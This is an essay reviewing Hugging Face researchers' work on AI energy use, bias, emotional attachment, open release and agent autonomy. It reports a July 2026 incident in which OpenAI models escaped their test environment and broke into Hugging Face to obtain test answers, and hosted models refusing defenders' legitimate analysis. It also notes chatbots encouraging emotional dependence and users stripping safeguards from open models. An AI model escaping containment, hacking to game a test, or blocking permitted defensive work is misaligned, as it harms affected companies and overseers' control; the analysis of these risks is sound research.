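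Much of the difference probably comes from batching, in which a GPU processes many requests together. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (October 2026) compared batching with handling one request at a time for seven model setups. Energy per token was 6.6 times higher on average without batching. The most efficient setup then used 9.8 joules per token, or about 2.7 Wh for a 1,000-token answer. Dividing by 6.6 gives about 0.4 Wh, which is close to Google's and OpenAI's figures and makes them plausible for fairly short answers from a busy service.

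The AI Energy Score is meant to compare models under equal conditions, so this does not make it wrong. However, the benefit of batching ranged from 2.9-fold to 18.5-fold, so the most efficient model in a one-at-a-time test may not be the most efficient in a busy data centre. The choice of model still matters a great deal, because the energy needs of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, can differ by a factor of 300 on some tasks (Michigan Engineering, 2026).

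Estimates also differ in what they count. Google included idle machines and cooling, which the AI Energy Score omits, but left out training. A median also reveals little about the longest requests, which may account for much of the energy. Choosing a unit is even harder for AI agents, which carry out a series of actions. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) treats an agent's task as several queries but excludes the extra energy for using tools and managing long contexts.

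### Disclosure and the rebound effect

More disclosure would settle some of the factual questions, but developers now disclose less than before. Reuel and colleagues found that environmental reporting scores averaged 2.25 out of 3 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 and 0.18 for those from the third quarter of 2025. The 2022 average covers only four models, but the decline also appears when they compare successive models from the same company. One developer told them that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies avoided reporting what might make them look bad.

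*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists ten companies that disclose none of the key environmental information, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Google is on the list despite its estimate for Gemini prompts, because the index covers the impact of building a model. Meta reported training emissions of 1,999 tonnes, about 80 times the narrow estimate for BLOOM.

Luccioni has campaigned against this secrecy. *Misinformation by Omission* (2025), which she co-wrote, argues that competition does not justify it, since food companies compete while listing their ingredients. The AI Energy Score also offers sample contract terms that require suppliers to disclose energy use. Closed-model developers can run the test privately and upload the results, but they have little incentive to do so because the label is voluntary and they can sell their models without it. All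 40 models in the December 2025 round were openly available.

Even complete energy figures for each answer would not show whether AI's total energy use will fall. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal consumption, because people found new uses for the cheaper power. In *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (2025), Luccioni, Emma Strubell and Kate Crawford apply this idea, known as Jevons' paradox, to AI. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) gives two conditions for a direct rebound: computing becomes more efficient, and demand for it is elastic, meaning that people use more when the price falls.

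A rebound in usage may cancel only part of an efficiency saving. Total energy use rises only if usage grows by a larger factor than efficiency. According to *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026), Google reported a 33-fold fall in energy for the median Gemini prompt within a year. If all prompts had improved equally, the number of prompts would have had to grow more than 33-fold for Gemini's total energy use to rise. Google didn't include the number of prompts with its estimate, so outsiders can't check whether the total rose.

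*Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (November 2026) finds that operational improvements across the industry now go into more capable systems instead of lower energy use, and that AI is driving a surge in US electricity demand. This fits the rebound argument but doesn't prove it, because companies competing for customers might have built many of the same data centres even if efficiency had improved more slowly. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to estimate how much AI people would have used at the old cost.

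Anthony Harding and Juan Moreno-Cruz reach a less alarming conclusion in *Watts and Bots*, which the University of Waterloo publicised in 2026. They estimated how much more American industries would produce by adopting AI, and how much energy the extra production would take. The estimated increase in energy use and emissions was a small fraction of one percent of the national totals.

That result is compatible with rapid growth in data centres, because the study examines AI's effect through the wider economy. Average energy use per unit of output is also a poor guide to an industry that is suddenly building large computing facilities. Treating a 30-fold increase in energy use for reasoning as a forecast of national emissions would be the opposite mistake. Data centres that use a small share of a country's electricity can still place a large load on a local grid, and the local scale is often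 more useful for deciding where to build.

### Stereotypes, values and attachment

*Stable Bias* (2023), by Luccioni, Akiki, Mitchell and Jernite, is the group's best-known study of bias. It examined three image generators from 2022, DALL-E 2 and two versions of Stable Diffusion. Measuring bias in their images was difficult because a generated person has no actual gender or ethnicity to record, and guessing from appearance would repeat the stereotypes under study.

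The researchers first generated portraits from prompts that named different genders and ethnicities, and software sorted these images into 24 groups by visual similarity. They then generated portraits of people in about 150 professions and matched each image to the nearest group. If most portraits for a profession matched groups that came from prompts for white men, the researchers could report a lack of diversity without assigning a gender or ethnicity to any individual figure.

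Across roughly 96,000 images, all three systems overrepresented the groups associated with whiteness and masculinity, and DALL-E 2 was the least diverse. MIT Technology Review reported that DALL-E 2 depicted white men 97% of the time for prompts such as "CEO" and "director". The method avoids labelling individuals, but it depends on how the systems depict people when a prompt names their identity, and those images may be stereotyped. The results also describe systems that developers have long since replaced.

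For text, Mitchell and a large international team released SHADES in 2025, a dataset of more than 300 stereotypes in 16 languages. Earlier tests were mostly in English, and translating them misses stereotypes that English speakers don't have. Fluent speakers therefore collected stereotypes from their own cultures, and others checked them. Every model tested reproduced stereotypes, but how strongly it did so varied considerably by model and language. Some models defended a stereotype with pseudoscience or invented historical evidence. This is worse than repeating the stereotype because readers may mistake the answer for scholarship.

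The group has also built CIVICS, a multilingual dataset for testing how models respond to statements about contested subjects such as immigration and surrogacy. Hugging Face's Evaluate library includes measures of toxic language, of how favourably a model describes different groups, and of hurtful sentence completions.

INTIMA, a 2025 test by Lucie-Aimée Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, measures how chatbots respond when people become emotionally attached to them. Its 368 prompts cover 31 kinds of behaviour drawn from psychological theory and users' own accounts. The researchers classified each reply as encouraging companionship (such as telling a lonely user that the chatbot will always be there), maintaining boundaries (such as reminding the user that it is software) or neutral.

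Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude 4 all encouraged companionship much more often than they maintained boundaries, though the models differed markedly. Whether this is harmful depends on the user. A warm reply may comfort someone in the short term and also make it easier to avoid other people over time, and a test of single replies can't distinguish these effects.

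## What does it argue about open release, agents and AGI, and what do critics reply?

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access to AI models, based on how developers released systems between 2018 and 2022. People often use only two categories, open and closed.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement | DeepMind's Gopher |
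| Gradual or staged | More of the system over time | GPT-2, in four sizes over nine months |
| Hosted | Use through the developer's own interface | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | Use from the customer's own programs | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The model's parameters | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Parameters, data, code and documentation | BLOOM |

Towards the closed end, a developer can watch for misuse and block users, but a few rich companies hold the power. Towards the open end, outsiders can audit and adapt a system, but also remove its filters. Gating, which requires people to accept conditions or ask permission before getting access, can apply at any level in between. Solaiman considers it unreliable for downloads, because an approved user can pass the files on. Stable Diffusion's developer began with hosted access, and the parameters leaked 12 days later.

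The levels are imprecise. Staged release describes timing and can end at any other level. BLOOM counts as fully open even though BigScience withheld more than half the components of the model's training data.

Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, add that making a model available doesn't mean people can use it. They divide access into resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (the software and skill needed) and utility (what the system is good for, including which languages it handles). Anyone could download Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but running it locally took at least eight GPUs costing about $200,000. People with no technical skill, meanwhile, could open a closed chatbot or a deepfake app in a browser. On this view, a ready-made demo can matter more than the model file behind it, which is awkward for Hugging Face because it hosts both.

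### Ethical openness and two hard cases

Hugging Face calls its position "ethical openness". In its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* (2023), Solaiman, Pistilli and their colleagues rejected an "all-or-nothing" view of release and listed controls between hosting everything and deleting it. Any user can flag a model, and the company asks the model's owner to respond publicly. If users flag a model as high-risk, Hugging Face can show it less prominently, ask the owner to gate it or make it private, or disable access. The company followed this in June 2023 with a content policy that has consent as its core value, covering both what users see and how models represent people's identities (*Announcing our new Community Policy*, 2023).

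The company had rushed out its gating feature a year earlier because of one model, GPT-4chan. The YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had trained it on more than 130 million posts from a 4chan message board known for far-right hate, and his bot then posted over 30,000 messages there. Hugging Face had no content policy for such a case, according to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023).

KCramer started the discussion on the Hub, in *Decision to Post*, by asking why Kilcher had let the bot post unfiltered. Delangue called the experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" but said that, after much internal debate, the company would keep the model up if its card carried clear warnings and visitors couldn't run it on the page. He thought researchers could use it to study toxic text that was already in other models' training data. Kilcher challenged his critics to name a harm that GPT-4chan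 made possible and freely available models such as GPT-2 did not. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and safety researcher, wanted people applying for access to the model to describe their research and sign an agreement, as they do for sensitive medical data. Other users pointed out that the real danger was automated posting, which required only downloading the model.

Hugging Face gated the model on June 7, 2022, and later blocked access completely. By then people had downloaded it more than 1,000 times (Fortune, 2022), and a user had posted copies on other sites. Delangue's case for research access was reasonable, but Oakden-Rayner's proposal would also have preserved that access. Leaving the model open while the company debated made every later control much weaker.

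The second case tested the consent policy. Civitai, a site for sharing image generators, had been the main host of models of real people until it banned them in May 2025 under pressure from payment processors. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found over 34,000 model variants intended to generate images of identifiable people, the overwhelming majority on Civitai. After the ban, Civitai users organised an archive and moved many of the models to the Hub. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported in July that most depicted female celebrities. The uploaders gave the models bland names such as "Test model", and a separate website showed which file depicted whom.

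Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions. It did reply to Transformer, which reported in *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* that it had found a model for making sexual images of a teenage-looking likeness of an actress. A spokeswoman said staff were "always working on identifying content" that broke the rules and asked people to report it. After Transformer sent a list of links, the company removed only some of the models and did not ban the most prolific uploaders.

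The policy forbids sexual content made without consent, but 404 Media noted that it does not expressly forbid models of real people, and some of those could be legitimate satire. This explains some hesitation over a model of Vladimir Putin, but not the decision to leave up models whose file names described pornography of a named woman. Flagging also works badly when uploaders hide what a file is for, because the person it depicts is unlikely to find it. A better option was to check uploads against a list of the deleted Civitai models held by University of Zurich researchers, which included each file's digital fingerprint. This would have caught exact copies, though not altered ones.

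A year later, AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) shifted the criticism from files to working tools. Researchers gave nine highly ranked image-editing models on Spaces an AI-generated picture of a woman and asked for a topless version, and seven produced one. The researchers also set up their own Spaces, which collected requests without producing images. Of these requests, 73% were sexual, and 83% of the sexual requests were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. Nearly 7% of the sexual requests targeted a minor.

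Hugging Face told WIRED, according to Senator Maggie Hassan's letter for the Joint Economic Committee, that there was a "gap" in the safeguards some developers had adopted, but that it could not technically filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. In August, AI Forensics built a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space will produce such images. Even if Hugging Face cannot filter every request, the prototype suggests that it could more easily test popular image-editing Spaces and suspend those that fail. It could not do the same with models that people have already downloaded.

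### Marginal risk

Kilcher's challenge to his critics was a crude version of an argument that researchers later made more carefully. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), which Jernite co-wrote, begins with what sets open-weight models apart. More people can get them, users can customise them and run them on their own machines, and developers can neither withdraw them nor monitor their use. These properties produce both the benefits, such as independent research and competition, and the risks.

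The next premise is that open release should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the risk a released model adds beyond existing tools such as web search or closed models. A model that explains a dangerous pathogen adds little risk if Wikipedia has the same explanation. Anyone claiming that open release is dangerous should therefore identify a specific threat, the existing risk and the existing defences, then give evidence of added risk, consider how easily society could adapt, and state the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues applied these six steps to seven studies of misuse and found six of the studies incomplete. They concluded that the studies did not establish an increased risk, but added that this did not make the studies wrong.

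The framework does not always favour openness. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be low for automated searches for software flaws but considerable for sexual deepfakes, because open models can learn a particular person's likeness and run on a laptop. They called crackdowns on distributing models tailored for this purpose "feasible and warranted". Seventeen months later, journalists found such models on Hugging Face, Jernite's employer.

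Critics object most strongly to the burden of proof, because if a developer can't recall a model, evidence of harm arrives too late to help. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) argues that some future models may be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first. Solaiman had made a similar point in her gradient paper, writing that waiting for long-term evidence is "infeasible for high-risk and powerful systems". Using already released models as the baseline is also a problem, because each new model can seem to add little risk while the total risk grows large.

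Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) take the objection seriously in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which was co-developed by Z.ai, the Chinese maker of the open-weight GLM models. They explain that users can remove a model's safeguards by training it further, and can accidentally weaken them even by training on harmless data. A developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it. They conclude that open-weight models need stricter warning thresholds before release than closed ones. However, they found no substantial evidence that openness worsens the risk of humans losing control of AI, and accept that the benefits of openness can outweigh its risks.

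This position is better than both a general presumption for release and a general ban. Marginal risk is the right quantity to estimate, but delaying a decision should require less evidence of danger the harder the decision is to reverse.

### In Washington and Brussels

The company has made a broader case to governments than its researchers have. In his June 2023 testimony to the House science committee, Delangue argued that open science and open-source AI spread economic gains and prevent "black box" systems that outsiders can't examine. In March 2024, Hugging Face answered the Commerce Department's questions about open-weight models. The department's report, published that July, used the idea of marginal risk and recommended that the government monitor open models instead of restricting them. In September, Hugging Face commented on draft federal guidance about misuse.

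The filings also cover the group's other interests. In its response on generative AI to the standards agency NIST, Hugging Face (2024) emphasised data provenance, transparency and environmental sustainability. By March 2025, when the Trump administration asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan, the company was presenting openness chiefly as a source of American competitiveness and security.

In July 2023, Hugging Face joined GitHub, Creative Commons and others to argue that publishing open-source components in a public repository should not by itself trigger the EU AI Act's obligations. The final Act partially exempts open-source developers, but the exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The company then commented on all three drafts of the code of practice for these models, with a separate submission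 on systemic risk. Hugging Face's business is hosting open models, so it has a commercial interest in these rules, and its filings are weaker evidence about risk than its researchers' papers.

### The break-in of July 2026

In July 2026 the argument about open models became an immediate problem for Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with their usual refusals reduced. The models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to find the answers to the test, though nobody had told them to attack the company. OpenAI (2026) called it "an unprecedented cyber incident".

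Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Fortune (2026) identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Staff then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. By the company's account, GLM-5.2 helped analyse the intrusion after it had been detected, though some press accounts credit the model with detecting it.

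Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own hardware, but added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". In OpenAI's announcement, Delangue said the incident proved that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety, and that it would be "solved in the open". David Sacks, the White House adviser, argued on X that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle" (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

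Safety advocates drew a different lesson. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, puts open models three to six months behind the closed ones that carried out the attack. Once they catch up, anyone will be able to download models with similar abilities and try to remove their safeguards. Dozens of companies signed a letter against banning open-weight models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposed a ban, but wanted the government to test every model above a certain level of capability, open or closed, before release.

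The incident undermines the idea that keeping a model closed keeps it contained, and it shows a real benefit of open models to a defender. It is much weaker evidence on whether developers should release the most capable ones. OpenAI has since given Hugging Face access to its programme for trusted security teams, which addresses the refusals without publishing any parameters, though the defender may then have to send its data outside its own systems. Kapoor and colleagues' 2024 finding of low cyber risk is also out of date. They knew of no malicious users who had used open models to automate the search for software flaws, and they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. AI systems can now find and exploit unknown flaws without human direction, and in July the defenders were the ones denied access.

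### How much control to give an agent

Seventeen months before the break-in, Mitchell, Ghosh, Luccioni and Pistilli (2025) warned in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* about systems acting outside human control. They rank systems by how much the model decides.

| Level | What the model controls | What people still control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything |
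| Router | Which path the program takes | How each function works |
| Tool call | Which function to run, and with what inputs | Which functions are available |
| Multi-step agent | What to do, when, and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | Writing and running new code | Nothing |

Mitchell and colleagues examined how more autonomy would affect 14 values, including privacy, safety, efficiency and truthfulness. Some benefits grow with autonomy, because a more capable assistant needs less guidance. Risks grow too, because errors compound over a series of steps, and an agent with access to someone's messages and bank account can do more damage than one without. At the first four levels of autonomy, developers decide what code the agent can use and can block dangerous actions in advance, but an agent that writes its own code can take actions that nobody thought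 to block. In 1980, people prevented a disaster by checking other warning systems after computers falsely reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way.

The paper argues persuasively that risk rises as people give up control. Its claim to find "no clear benefit" in full autonomy is less persuasive, because it lists benefits of autonomy in general. The boundary of full autonomy is also hard to apply. In the table of levels, an agent is fully autonomous if it creates and runs new code, which would include the coding agents that many programmers now use every day. Hugging Face's own smolagents library helps people build agents that act by writing code. Elsewhere the paper defines full autonomy as running code "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude a coding agent confined to a secure environment.

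The second definition is more useful, but it makes autonomy depend on how well the confinement works. OpenAI had put its models in a restricted environment, and they got out. This supports Mitchell and colleagues' fear that agents will override their guardrails. It also means developers can't rule out full autonomy just by choosing a lower level on the scale. They have to test whether the limits hold, and the paper calls for new ways to do this. A ban on all code-writing agents would be hard to enforce now and would take useful tools from defenders, including Hugging Face, which used AI agents to investigate the break-in.

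### AGI and present harms

Members of the group have long argued that talk of humanlike AI distracts from what companies are doing now. In June 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, said that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Gebru and Mitchell replied in the *Washington Post* that they had warned Google that people might believe this. They argued that people readily imagine a mind behind fluent text, and that companies encourage the mistake by presenting their products as steps towards humanlike intelligence. Pistilli's paper of the same year, *What Lies Behind AGI*, focused on the workers behind AI systems and the risk that language models would spread a single culture.

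In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, replied that the letter focused on hypothetical future minds and overlooked exploited workers, data taken on a mass scale and the concentration of power. They wanted regulation that would make companies disclose their training data and take responsibility for what their systems do.

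*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) develops this suspicion into a fuller argument. Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face are among its 16 authors. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks, but researchers disagree about which tasks and how to measure them. The paper argues that the shared term creates an illusion of agreement, and that a vague goal makes weak experiments hard to refute and hides political choices. For example, OpenAI's public definition refers to outperforming people at "most economically valuable work", and a reported agreement with Microsoft set the threshold at $100 billion in profits, but neither measures whether people are better off.

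Blili-Hamelin and colleagues add that luck and money can make a goal popular without making it worthwhile, that "generality" lets developers put off deciding what a system is for, and that the pursuit of AGI leaves out other disciplines and the communities it will affect. They recommend pursuing many specific goals at once and having a wider range of people choose them. One possible objection is that AGI only needs a better definition. They concede that this could fix some of the problems, but doubt that any definition would remove the hype.

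Much of this is right about how to run a research field, but it doesn't answer the main safety argument, which doesn't depend on a definition of AGI. Safety researchers worry that a capable system pursuing almost any goal may take harmful steps to reach it, and that people may be unable to stop it. This closely matches OpenAI's account of the July attack, in which its models were "hyperfocused" on solving a test and went to extreme lengths to do so. The models did not have to be conscious, or generally intelligent by anyone's definition, to do that.

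The group can fairly reply that a company chose to run the test with reduced safeguards and weak containment and should be accountable for the result. The incident was both a present harm caused by a corporate decision and the kind of failure that safety researchers had predicted. Mitchell and colleagues come close to combining these two views in the agents paper, where they compare the danger of unpredictable agents to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment about an AI that pursues a trivial goal with disastrous results. Kapoor and colleagues, by contrast, set aside AI takeover as speculative. That was a legitimate limit for a paper on misuse, but it means their framework can't be used to assess whether releasing a model would make a loss of control more likely.

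The two camps' practical proposals overlap in several places. ROOST, a nonprofit that started in 2025 with backing from companies including OpenAI and Google, offers platforms free, open-source safety tools. Ghosh and Lucie-Aimée Kaffee, both of Hugging Face, have worked with the security researcher Sven Cattell on coordinated flaw disclosure, a standard way for outsiders to report an AI system's failures and for developers to respond. The "Stochastic Parrots" authors agreed with the pause letter on watermarks, which are hidden signals that identify AI-generated media. Tse and colleagues warn, however, that users of open-weight models can remove these watermarks.
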